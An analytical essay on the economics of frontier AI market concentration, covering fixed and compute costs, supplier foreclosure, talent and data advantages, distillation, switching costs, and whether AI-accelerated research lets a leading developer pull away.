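The reply is sound, but "more than double" is too low a threshold. Revenue has to pay for serving customers as well as for training, and a second entrant also pushes prices down. In the invented example, a monopolist's margin had to be 2.5 times the fixed cost before there was room for a second developer, even though the two split the market evenly.

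Real rivals don't split the margin evenly. If the three survivors in the example divided their $192 billion in the proportions 50, 30 and 20 percent, they would get $96 billion, $57.6 billion and $38.4 billion, and only the largest could pay $60 billion. But if the smallest left, the total margin would rise to $240 billion. The other two, keeping their relative sizes, would earn $150 billion and $90 billion, so both could pay and neither would have a monopoly. The second developer can pay as long as its share of a two-firm market stays above 25 percent.

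OpenAI's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were about 37 percent of the combined sales of OpenAI and Anthropic. If margins divided in the same way and both companies had the same fixed cost, their total margin would need to be at least 2.7 times that cost for OpenAI to cover its own. Unequal shares make Forethought's condition harder to meet, but they don't overturn its conclusion that the cost of compute may leave room for more than one developer.

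### What a frontier developer actually spends

Goldstein and Salib argue that fixed costs are small relative to the market. GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million to train, and they cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion. They compare these costs with perhaps $5 billion for running the models and more than $13 billion in expected revenue for OpenAI in 2025. On those figures, one year's margin would pay for eight GPT-5 training runs.

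But to stay at the frontier, a developer must pay for experiments, failed runs and researchers as well as the training run, and then do so again for the next model. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier companies lose money, and attribute this mainly to spending on research, development and growth rather than to earlier investments failing to pay off. That is probably true, but a company that stopped its research would soon fall behind the frontier, so most research spending belongs in F.

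Anthropic's accounts suggest the size of the full cost. In 2025 it had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and operating expenses of $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Its operating loss was therefore about $8 billion. An operating loss equals fixed costs minus margin, so unless Anthropic sold its services for less than they cost to provide, its fixed costs were at least $8 billion. That is eight times the speculative figure for training GPT-5, and Anthropic was then much smaller than OpenAI.

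Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about seven times its half-year average for 2025, while its spending on compute was about 2.4 times the 2025 average. Revenue was $16.286 billion and compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045 as Electricity Costs* (2026). Compute cost Anthropic 55 cents for every dollar of sales, down from $1.59 in 2025. Mowshowitz reports an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent for the third quarter.

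At Anthropic, then, revenue grew enough to cover costs in 2026, at least for a while. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in a single quarter, but a fast-growing company can report a loss even when each of its models earns back its cost. Suppose that a developer spends $1 billion on a model that earns a margin of $2 billion the next year, and that in the same year it spends $3 billion on a successor. The company reports a loss of $1 billion that year, even though its first model earned back twice its cost. Whether OpenAI is in that position depends on what its next models earn, which nobody outside the company can check. One company covering its costs while its closest rival does not is consistent with room for one, two or three developers.

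Anthropic has committed to costs far above its current ones. Reuters puts its cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations at $518 billion. IBTimes UK reports that they cover a decade and that Anthropic must pay about 80 percent whether or not it uses the capacity. The obligations average roughly $52 billion a year, which is nearly three times Anthropic's rate of spending in early 2026 and would take up 77 percent of its revenue if revenue stayed at its third-quarter level. MarketWatch's total of $807 billion, which IBTimes UK also reports, includes spending that may never happen, so the $518 billion figure is the better guide to what Anthropic must pay.

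These contracts also change which costs are fixed. A developer that rents computers by the hour can cut its bill when customers leave, but one with such a contract must pay regardless of use, so much of its cost of serving customers becomes part of F. Serving one more customer then costs almost nothing until capacity is full, so a developer with idle machines has a strong reason to cut prices. A fall in demand could therefore start a price war when developers are least able to afford one.

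### Paying less to follow

A developer can reduce its fixed cost by staying behind the leader. Goldstein and Salib expect competition to last mainly for this reason. They cite an estimate that better training methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of ability every eight months. They also point to scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with training compute. Performance rises slowly with compute, so a model slightly worse than the best can cost far less.

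The savings from better training methods are large over two years but modest over six months. If the cost halves every eight months, a developer that waits six months still pays about 59 percent of what the leader paid, and one that waits two years pays 12.5 percent. In late 2024, DeepSeek's V3 outperformed the original GPT-4, then 21 months old, at a reported training cost of just over $5 million, around a twentieth of GPT-4's. At the halving rate, the cost would have fallen only to about a sixth. DeepSeek's figure excludes the research that made such a cheap run possible, although Goldstein and Salib reply that anyone can now use the results.

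Because other developers can follow the leaders cheaply, a lasting monopoly over AI in general is very unlikely. But the same competition could leave room for fewer developers at the *frontier*. A leader can charge high prices only for tasks that cheaper models can't yet do, and followers keep catching up on those tasks. This lowers the leaders' margins (M in the survival condition) without lowering the cost of leading (F).

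Some customers are already switching to cheaper models. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) cites a September 2026 survey of 200 companies, which found that open-weight models account for more than a third of the tokens businesses use, up from 23 percent a year earlier. Microsoft and Meta, both large customers of Anthropic, have cut their internal use of Claude in favour of their own systems to save money. The share of tokens overstates how much revenue the leading developers have lost, because open-weight models are cheap and businesses might never have paid a frontier model's price for many of those uses.

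### Why a bigger market may not hold more developers

So far this section has treated F as fixed by technology, but in practice developers choose how much to spend, partly to outdo each other. The economist John Sutton built a theory of industrial concentration around such choices in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is one that a firm can't recover if it leaves the market. If technology fixes that cost, as when every firm needs one plant of a standard size, a growing market has room for more firms. But if firms can attract customers by spending more on research or advertising, it becomes worthwhile for each firm to spend more as the market grows. Sutton called these costs endogenous because they arise from competition. He tested the theory on food and drink industries in six countries, where firms tried to outspend each other mainly on advertising.

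In the invented example, if margins quadruple and the fixed cost stays at $60 billion, the market has room for six developers instead of three. But if the developers respond by quadrupling their spending too, the extra money goes into better models and the market still has room for only three.

Sutton's mechanism requires that extra spending buy noticeably better products and that many customers switch to get them. Frontier AI meets the first requirement unusually well, because scaling laws let a developer roughly predict how much its models will improve with more compute. Korinek and Vipra say this makes investing less uncertain. Anthropic's prospectus supports the second requirement. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic attributes growth in usage and revenue to new models, and considers a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases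 necessary to stay competitive.

The number of leading developers also fits the theory. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about nine times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as the whole generative AI market was worth in 2023. Over the same period, the number of leading developers went from one to four and then to three. If fixed costs had stayed the same while the market grew this much, there should have been many more. But three years is a short test, and the chip shortage or a lack of experienced researchers could also have kept entrants out.

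Sutton's theory fits AI less well where customers want different things. His later work on research-intensive industries found that escalation has less effect when a market divides into separate niches, because a lead in one niche doesn't win customers in another. AI has such niches in programming, where Anthropic is strong, in mathematics, where OpenAI is strong, and in cheap models. But these niches are only weakly separated, since the same base model serves nearly all of them and each new generation tends to improve on the last across most fields. Sutton's theory explains why a huge market might support only a handful of frontier developers, but it sets a minimum level of concentration and doesn't predict that just one will remain.

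### Who supplies the money and the machines

Developers pay for new models before those models earn anything, so they need capital as well as margins. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Mowshowitz. Goldstein and Salib cite a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI in February 2026, with money from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Very few start-ups could raise sums this large, but two companies younger than Google's AI business did, which is evidence that a company doesn't have to be an established technology giant to fund frontier models.

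Bloomberg Opinion reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together are expected to spend $1.3 trillion on data centres, chips and computing power through 2030. They increasingly borrow, or get others to borrow for them. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that in June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's bonds rate one notch below investment grade and that its junior debt yields about 8.5 percent. At that rate, interest on $36 billion would be about $3 billion a year.

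Much of the computing hardware belongs to companies that build models themselves. Mowshowitz cites a Wall Street Journal breakdown of around $450 billion in cloud agreements that Anthropic has signed. Google's share is $111 billion, Amazon's $110 billion and Microsoft's $31 billion, together more than half the total. Up to $86 billion more will go to two smaller companies, Nscale and Lambda, for the use of Nvidia chips. Akimitsu estimates that the three largest cloud companies hold 63 percent of the cloud market and that one firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. He warns that cloud revenue is an imperfect proxy for the number of installed machines, since much of it comes from ordinary business computing.

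A developer that owns its machines has lower costs than one that rents them, because rent includes the supplier's profit. Suppose $40 billion of the $60 billion fixed cost in the example is rented compute, and a quarter of the rent is the supplier's profit. A developer that owned the same machines would pay $50 billion in total, so it could survive a fall in margins that drove out a renting rival with an equally good model.

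### Suppliers that are also rivals

A company is vertically integrated when it operates at more than one stage of production, as Google does. Korinek and Vipra note that this can help customers, because an integrated company doesn't add a separate profit at each stage. The danger is *foreclosure*, in which a company that controls a scarce input withholds it from rivals or charges them so much for it that they can't compete.

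A supplier that forecloses a rival loses a customer. Suppose a cloud company earns $5 billion a year in profit by renting machines to a rival developer. If it refuses to renew the contract, the developer shrinks and its customers, who are worth $8 billion a year in profit to whoever serves them, go elsewhere. When several other good models are available, perhaps a quarter of those customers choose the cloud company's own model. The company would gain $2 billion and lose $5 billion, so it keeps supplying the rival. When only one or two alternatives remain, three-quarters of the customers may choose its model. Cutting off the rival is then profitable, because the company gains $6 billion and still loses only $5 billion.

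Cloud companies therefore have little reason to withhold compute from developers while there are many of them, and more reason as their number falls. The number could then fall from three to one faster than it fell from six to three. Withholding compute also works only if the rival can't rent it elsewhere. Anthropic has protected itself by running its models on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, which gives it a genuine choice of suppliers, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. It could still run short of compute temporarily if a supplier withdrew. The original contract between Anthropic and SpaceX, disclosed in May 2026, allowed either side to leave with 90 days' notice, which is little time to replace a large data centre.

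A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report published in January 2025, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. FTC staff warned that such deals could make it costly for a developer to switch suppliers, could limit other developers' access to computing and engineers, and could give cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lacked. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

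Some of those ties have since loosened. When Korinek and Vipra wrote in 2024, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and they thought it could use that position to stifle a company whose models competed with its own. According to KubeDojo's *The Monopoly*, an April 2026 amendment moved the two companies from exclusivity towards a non-exclusive licence, with Microsoft as primary partner. Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers, has invested in OpenAI too. Mowshowitz explains that Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares without votes, so their influence comes mainly from their contracts with the company.

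Currently, money from compute suppliers probably keeps more developers at the frontier than the developers' own margins alone would. Bloomberg Opinion argues that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon profit whether a business uses Claude, ChatGPT or a cheap open-weight model from China. Nvidia also has good reason to prefer several customers to one, since a lone developer could demand lower prices or design its own chips. This support will last only as long as it benefits the suppliers. It also gives a few companies considerable influence over how many developers there are, even though none of them controls the best model.

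### If the money runs out

A financial crash could reduce the number of developers even if the market had room for all of them in the long run. Developers are spending more than they earn and depend on investors to cover the difference. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator compares a forecast of $5 trillion in investment by 2030 with AI revenue in the tens of billions. His revenue figure is out of date, since Anthropic and OpenAI alone had combined annualized revenue of more than $100 billion by October 2026, but the gap is still very large. New debt in 2026 comes to $570 billion, according to Persuasion.

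Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like those of the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893 bankrupted many American railways, J.P. Morgan and other bankers combined them into a few large systems, which took over the still-useful tracks.

AI developers could go the same way. Lenders could become nervous and stop financing data centres. A developer with large losses might then be unable to raise its next round, yet still owe its cloud suppliers for capacity it no longer needs. It could default, or sell itself to a company with profits from another business, very possibly the supplier it owes. US antitrust law can allow such a sale, even if it would otherwise be illegal, when the developer would fail without it and no less harmful buyer exists.

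A company may be able to absorb an AI developer without a merger. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and paid $650 million to license its technology. Korinek and Vipra cite similar deals between Amazon and Adept and between Google and Character.ai, and suspect that the rising cost of frontier models played an important part in all three.

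Investors had become more anxious by November 2026. Krugman reports in *After the Bubble Bursts* that shares in the largest data-centre builders had fallen 27 percent from their peak and that insurance against default on AI companies' bonds had become much more expensive, but doesn't claim to know whether this was the turning point. Anthropic's cash would last for some time, and its commitments are spread over many years. OpenAI looks more exposed because its losses are larger and it has postponed its listing. Google is the safest of the three because Alphabet can pay for AI with advertising revenue.

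A crash would also make entry cheaper for new developers. Bankrupt data-centre operators would sell their chips at a discount, and engineers would accept lower pay. If the survivors no longer had to outspend each other, F would fall along with the margins. A single company probably wouldn't buy all the failing developers, because Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta could each afford to rescue a developer and have reasons to stop one another from getting it. A bust would thus more plausibly leave two or three developers, all inside large technology companies, than one.

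## Whether talent, data and know-how stay with the leader

A developer with enough money and computing power still needs people who have trained large models before, data to train on, methods that work and customers who will pay. If these assets accumulate with the leader, a new company can raise billions and still fail to catch up, whereas the leader has to keep rebuilding its advantage if they spread to followers.

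### Why researchers gather at the leading developers

Korinek and Vipra give two reasons why talent concentrates. Researchers want to work where there is enough compute to build the most advanced models, and developers use access to compute to recruit them. Researchers also get more done alongside other strong researchers. Both reasons favour whoever is already ahead, so an entrant often has to hire people away from the leaders and pay them extra to move.

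Higher pay can't quickly produce more of these people. They learn to run a training job on ten thousand chips by running one, and very few companies have that many chips. A headhunter told the Chinese technology outlet 智能涌现 that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training (*从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*). Universities are also losing the people who would teach the next generation. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the share of AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to 73 percent in 2022.

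Pay has risen accordingly. OpenAI gave its roughly 4,000 employees shares worth an average of $1.5 million each in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis reported in Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*. That comes to about $6 billion, or four-fifths of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure that year. Meta offered some researchers nine-figure deals that year, according to Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer*. Estimates for China vary. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts top annual pay at 20 million yuan ($2.8 million), while 智能涌现 reports that a handful of people at each company can get more than 100 million yuan.

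Paying in shares helps companies that investors already believe in. It uses no cash, and an employee who expects a leading developer's shares to rise may prefer them to a larger salary elsewhere. But employees who join for the pay could leave for a better offer. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned staff that more and more people are joining for the money rather than the mission.

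### Who gained from the moves of 2025 and 2026

Many of the best-known job moves of 2026 in the United States strengthened the two leaders. Anthropic hired Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, in May. In June it hired John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for work on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues followed him. According to 新智元, Anthropic also recruited Ross Nordeen, a co-founder of xAI, and the economist Anton Korinek, who wrote his paper with Vipra before the move.

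Start-ups have found it easier to raise money than to keep their founders. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and took about 20 former OpenAI employees with her. The company raised $2 billion before it had a product, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*. One co-founder had returned to Meta by October, and two more senior people left for OpenAI in January 2026. Another co-founder, Lilian Weng, resigned in July, saying she was exhausted. Two days later, according to 新智元, she was reported to be taking charge of OpenAI's research on self-improving AI.

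A large developer that can't buy a start-up can still hire its founders. Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded. When that failed, Meta hired one of his co-founders.

People who leave leading developers have also founded rivals, including one of today's two leaders. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and five years later it was outselling OpenAI. More recently, David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's AI chief, raised $1 billion for AMI Labs, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Wielka ucieczka z Big Tech. Start-upy przejmują najlepsze mózgi AI*. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026, $1 billion would pay for about three weeks of compute. That is enough to test a new approach, but not to keep up with the leaders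 through several generations of large models.

In China, talent has moved between large companies. Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's main model team, Seed, in a year, and roughly 30 of them joined Tencent, ChinaTechNews reports. ByteDance employs so many AI staff that some departures are unsurprising. A recruiter quoted in the same article thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can still keep spending heavily on pre-training. If that number keeps falling, departing researchers will have fewer places to take what they know, and hiring from the leader will do less to help other developers keep up.

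### What people take with them

Chinese researchers call the knowledge behind a successful model its "recipe". It includes the model's size, the mix of training data, the order of the training stages and many small tricks. Much of it is never published, and knowing which experiments failed can be as valuable as knowing which one worked. 智能涌现 reports that one full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, or even more than 100 million. A new employee who prevents one failed experiment could therefore save the company several years of their salary.

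The same article gives two examples. Zhou Chang, who had led multimodal pre-training at Alibaba, joined ByteDance in 2024 and helped it make rapid progress on the technology behind its successful video model, Seedance. A core contributor to Z.ai's GLM-4.5 moved to Moonshot and worked on training its K3 model to write software as an agent, which was one of Z.ai's strengths. Some candidates reveal their employer's methods during job interviews. These accounts come largely from recruiters and industry insiders, and an excellent researcher would improve a new team even without bringing any secrets. Still, the accounts are consistent with developers paying much more for people who have already trained a large model.

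When a researcher leaves, the old employer loses their labour but usually keeps the knowledge, because colleagues have it too. The new employer gains both. Moves from a leader to a follower therefore narrow the gap in know-how, even if the leader replaces everyone who leaves. Most American frontier developers are based in California, where courts don't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still applies, but proving that someone used a method they remembered is hard.

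### What happened to xAI

xAI reached the top three within 17 months and later fell more than ten months behind the frontier, although it had money, chips and access to posts on Elon Musk's social network, X.

Half of xAI's twelve co-founders had left by February 2026, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Blasting News' *Fuga di talenti da OpenAI e xAI* (2026). Musk described the changes as a reorganisation that the company needed in order to grow. The company, now called SpaceXAI, still builds models, but it ranks behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the end of 2026. Newcomer says SpaceX is betting everything on Cursor, an AI coding tool.

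A shortage of chips can hardly explain why xAI fell behind, since it has capacity to rent to Anthropic. Losing experienced people is a more plausible cause, although it may also have been a consequence, since researchers prefer to work for whoever is ahead. Either way, xAI's history suggests that a developer with enough money can get near the frontier once, but needs a team that can do it again every few months to stay there.

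### How a model learns from its users

Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant to fix a bug, then accepts, edits or rejects the change it proposes. If the assistant's developer is allowed to use the record of this exchange, it can train the next model to prefer the kinds of changes that people accepted. A better model attracts more users, who supply more records. Economists call this a data feedback loop.

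Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, work out when such a loop protects a leader. In their model, a customer values a product at

s + f(N)

where s is its quality without any learning, N is the number of past customers and f(N) is the improvement that the firm has learned from them. An entrant wins only if its s exceeds the leader's by at least Δ, which is the leader's advantage from learning, averaged over the future with earlier periods weighted more heavily. Whoever wins the first round of customers wins every later round, by a growing margin.

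The size of Δ depends on how quickly the benefit of extra data falls. Suppose a leader has learned from 100 million users and a follower from 50 million. If every million users add one point of quality, the follower is 50 points behind and will stay behind. If instead every 10 million users close half of the remaining distance to a maximum of 100 points, the leader is at 99.9 and the follower at 96.9. The follower can then win with a product that is just over 3 points better in other ways. The next 10 million users would also improve the follower's product by 1.6 points and the leader's by only 0.05.

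In Hagiu and Wright's model, the leader still wins if the two firms learn equally well and their products are otherwise equal. Diminishing returns only reduce the advantage the follower needs to win. But a follower with a better algorithm can win with less data, because it expects to learn more from each customer and so can afford to charge less.

### Two opposite predictions about data

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, predict that a strong enough data loop will produce a monopoly. They ask what happens when one of several equal developers gets slightly ahead. In a simplified form, its lead grows if

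θ(1 − 1/N) × γ(1 − α) > δ

The first term is how much extra use a better model attracts. With their values (θ = 2.5 and N = 4 developers), a 1 percent better model gets about 1.9 percent more use. The second term is how much faster a model improves when its developer has more data. With γ = 1.3 and α = 0.35, it improves 0.845 percent faster for every 1 percent of extra data. The term on the right, which they set at 0.6, is how strongly the lead erodes. The two terms on the left multiply to about 1.6, which is more than 0.6, so the lead keeps growing until one developer has the whole market.

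Their full condition also multiplies the left side by the ratio of newly collected data to data that has gone out of date. They conclude that the market tips when developers collect data quickly enough relative to its decay. But their proof uses a steady state, in which new data exactly replaces old data. The ratio is then always 1, whatever the speed of collection or decay, so it can't affect whether the market tips. The outcome depends instead on how much extra data improves the model. With their other numbers unchanged, that effect would have to fall from 0.845 to below 0.32 to prevent a monopoly.

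According to Korinek and Vipra, Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, shows that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if the returns to additional data fall quickly enough. Zhang and Zhang differ from him in assuming increasing returns. In their model, doubling both compute and data makes a developer add capability almost two and a half times as fast.

Both assumptions have some support. Zhang and Zhang accept that a model's error in predicting text falls more and more slowly as data increases, but argue that the model's economic value can rise faster than its technical performance. For example, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time. Raising its accuracy to 99.9 percent per step lifts the completion rate to about 90 percent. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, make the same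 point about driver assistance, where the last small gains in accuracy are worth the most because errors can kill people.

But Zhang and Zhang's estimate of what user data contributes is almost certainly too high. They attribute 35 percent of a model's ability to compute and the rest to data and "algorithmic overhead", and they assume that all of a developer's data comes from its users. Developers also train on web pages, books, licensed collections and synthetic data (text that other models generate). Korinek and Vipra say user data isn't the main source of improvement, and cite a forecast that about 70 percent of GPT-5's training data would be synthetic. If users supplied less than about 38 percent of a developer's useful data, Zhang and Zhang's numbers would no longer imply a monopoly.

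The market's history also fits Gans better. ChatGPT has had the largest public audience since 2022, yet OpenAI's lead over its nearest rival has stayed at a few months. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in software engineering with fewer users. A narrower loop may still operate there, because Anthropic now sees a great deal of professional programming and could learn from it. Business contracts often stop developers from training on customers' data, which would weaken that loop.

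### Data that money can buy

Large technology companies have data that others lack. Google and Meta train on material from their own platforms, while many website owners have blocked other developers' crawlers, the programs that collect pages. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79 percent of US news sites in one sample blocked OpenAI's crawler. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, describes data as a way for dominant companies to extend their power from one market into another.

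However, a company with more data may still lack the data it needs. The founder of x.ai, a start-up whose software agent arranged meetings by email, argued that Google's huge store of emails and calendars was useless for his purpose because it contained no negotiations between an agent and a person. Developers of today's agents need records of software carrying out long tasks, and old search queries are of limited help.

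Gans (2024) concludes in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* that market power depends heavily on whether firms can trade data with one another. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) documents data deals from 2020 to 2025 and finds a fragmented market with five ways of setting prices. A well-funded entrant can buy news archives or pay experts to write new examples, but it can't readily buy the records of a rival's users, because the rival has good reason to refuse.

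A government could force the leader to share its data, which would help followers once they had it. But Hagiu and Wright point out that customers can end up worse off, because an entrant that expects to receive the data later has less reason to offer low prices now to collect its own.

### How methods reach followers

Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Most developers shared their research on model design freely until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They have since become more secretive, and Korinek and Vipra say that this has made it harder for new entrants to catch up.

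Releasing a product can show rivals that an approach works, even when the developer publishes nothing. OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release in September 2024 proved that the approach worked. Rivals could then stop hedging and assign their researchers to it. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later, as Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They argue that when a leader speeds up, it can therefore speed up its competitors too. DeepSeek released R1 so soon after o1 that it seems to have already been working on similar methods, so o1 was probably only part of the reason for R1's progress.

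Open-weight models spread ability more directly, because followers can build on a finished model. DeepSeek used Meta's Llama as the base for some smaller versions of R1, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1 itself. A company that builds on an open-weight model saves most of the cost of pre-training but inherits that model's limits.

Arbel and Tokson concede that some technologies spread less easily. For decades, a few companies and countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips, because success depends on factories and on manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. Training a large model also takes unwritten skill, as the high pay of experienced researchers shows. But the finished model is a file, and anyone who can use it can study what it does.

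### How much distillation recovers

To distil a rival's model, a follower writes a large set of questions, collects the model's answers, discards those that fail a check and trains its own model on the rest. The follower's model only has to learn to imitate good solutions, which is easier than finding them as the stronger model did.

Early results were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the imitations were about as good as ChatGPT, but tests showed that the imitations had mostly copied its style. On tasks that the training answers didn't cover well, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT.

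Distillation works much better for reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) compared two ways of improving the same open-weight model from Alibaba. One version learned by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, while the distilled version learned from R1's worked solutions.

| Test | Trial and error | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 78% |
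| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 43% |

The student model had about a twentieth of R1's parameters, so a larger one might have closed more of the gap. But DeepSeek was copying its own model and could see all of R1's reasoning. Customers of OpenAI's reasoning models see at most a summary of the reasoning, so a rival has less to learn from.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for many of the accounts to pass as busy customers. In February 2026, Anthropic said that it had built classifiers to flag suspicious traffic, tightened its checks on some types of account and begun sharing warning signs with other developers. The figures are Anthropic's own, and they don't measure how much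 the three companies' models improved as a result.

Nobody outside these companies can say how many months distillation saves them, because nobody can observe how the same developer would have done without it. A follower can't start copying a model until it has access to it, and must then collect the model's answers, train and test. Chinese developers have remained many months behind the American frontier even with distillation available to them, so copying seems to help followers stay competitive but not take the lead. A leader could prevent copying completely by keeping its best model for internal use, but then it couldn't sell access to that model.

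### What keeps customers from leaving

A product has a *network effect* when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people join. A *switching cost* is the money, time or convenience that a customer loses by changing supplier. Either can protect a leader whose product is no longer the best, but AI models differ a lot from earlier digital products.

| Product | What a user gains from other users | What a user loses by leaving |
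|---|---|---|
| Social network | Direct contact with them | Friends, followers and years of posts |
| Search engine | Better results, learned from their searches | Familiar habits and personalised results |
| Chatbot | Some training data | Saved conversations, preferences and habits |
| Model built into a company's software | Very little | Time spent adapting and retesting the software |

ChatGPT users get almost no direct benefit from one another, so friends don't have to switch together. Search is a closer comparison than social networks. Bing is free to try, yet Hagiu and Wright think Google probably benefits from network effects. Its results improve with everyone's searches and also adapt to each user, so people who expect to stay with a search engine want to choose the one others will choose.

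Chatbots could become more like search engines as they remember more about each user. Personalisation makes a chatbot harder to leave but doesn't attract new customers, who have no history with any chatbot. The leader would gain a lasting advantage only if it also learned a lot from users as a group, and the doubts about data loops apply to that kind of learning.

For now, habit is probably the leader's strongest protection. Korinek and Vipra say user inertia makes it vastly harder for a competitor to draw users away. Flat monthly subscriptions reinforce the habit, because few people want to pay for two chatbots. ChatGPT has remained the most popular chatbot with the public even though the best model has changed many times.

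Business customers switch more readily, as Anthropic's rise past OpenAI in revenue suggests. A company can also send easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one, so it doesn't have to choose a single supplier. Switching may become harder as companies build agents around one developer's tools and give those agents access to internal systems.

### Which assets have held back well-funded entrants

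Data has not been decisive. Meta and xAI fell behind despite having social networks to draw on, while Anthropic reached the frontier without a search engine or a social network. Secret methods haven't held followers back for long either.

Consumer habit has protected OpenAI's audience, but a rival has still earned enough elsewhere to stay at the frontier. A new entrant would find it much harder to replace ChatGPT as the public's usual chatbot than to sell to programmers.

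The most serious obstacle has been hiring and keeping experienced people. Thinking Machines raised billions and then lost several of its leaders to larger rivals, and xAI lost half its founders. But Meta spent enormous sums rebuilding its research team and got back to within about four months of OpenAI, so the shortage of talent has slowed a company that rich without shutting it out. A start-up with a billion dollars is far more vulnerable, because its rivals can hire away the few people who persuaded investors to fund it.

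## Whether AI that does AI research lets the leader pull away

Better researchers and methods haven't kept a leader ahead for long, because researchers change jobs and methods leak. But the leader also has the best AI, and it can use that AI to build the next model before any rival has access to the current one. This feedback loop is the most serious reason to expect a single winner, because it could turn a lead of a few months into one that rivals couldn't close however much they spent.

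The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. They study a weaker possibility, a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI alone keeps progress speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stops growing.

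The argument for a single winner has four premises:

1. AI speeds up AI research a great deal.
2. The leader has the best AI and uses it for research.
3. The leader's gains don't reach its rivals quickly.
4. Further progress doesn't become difficult fast enough to cancel the speed-up.

If all four premises hold, the gap between the leader and the rest should keep widening. AI progress could still explode if the third were false, but several developers would then go through the explosion together.

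### A constant lag and a growing gap

Suppose a follower takes the same path as the leader, three months later. At the old pace, it is three months of progress behind. Then the leader speeds up fourfold. Over the next three months, the leader makes a year's worth of old-pace progress, while the follower only reaches the point where the leader sped up. The follower then speeds up by the same amount, so the gap stays at one year of old-pace progress. If the speedup were tenfold, the gap would settle at two and a half years of old-pace progress, though the follower would still be only three months behind in time.

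The frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a three-month lag is a gap of 3.5 points. If progress were four times as fast, the same lag would be a gap of 14 points, and at ten times the pace it would be 35. By the rough conversion to task length, a 14-point lead would let the leader's models handle tasks about seven times as long as the follower's could.

The gap between the leader and a follower stops growing when the pace of progress stops rising, so it can widen without limit only if each generation of AI raises the pace again. But the gap can become enormous even if the follower makes no mistakes. A follower just as competent as the leader but three months behind could still have nothing comparable to sell.

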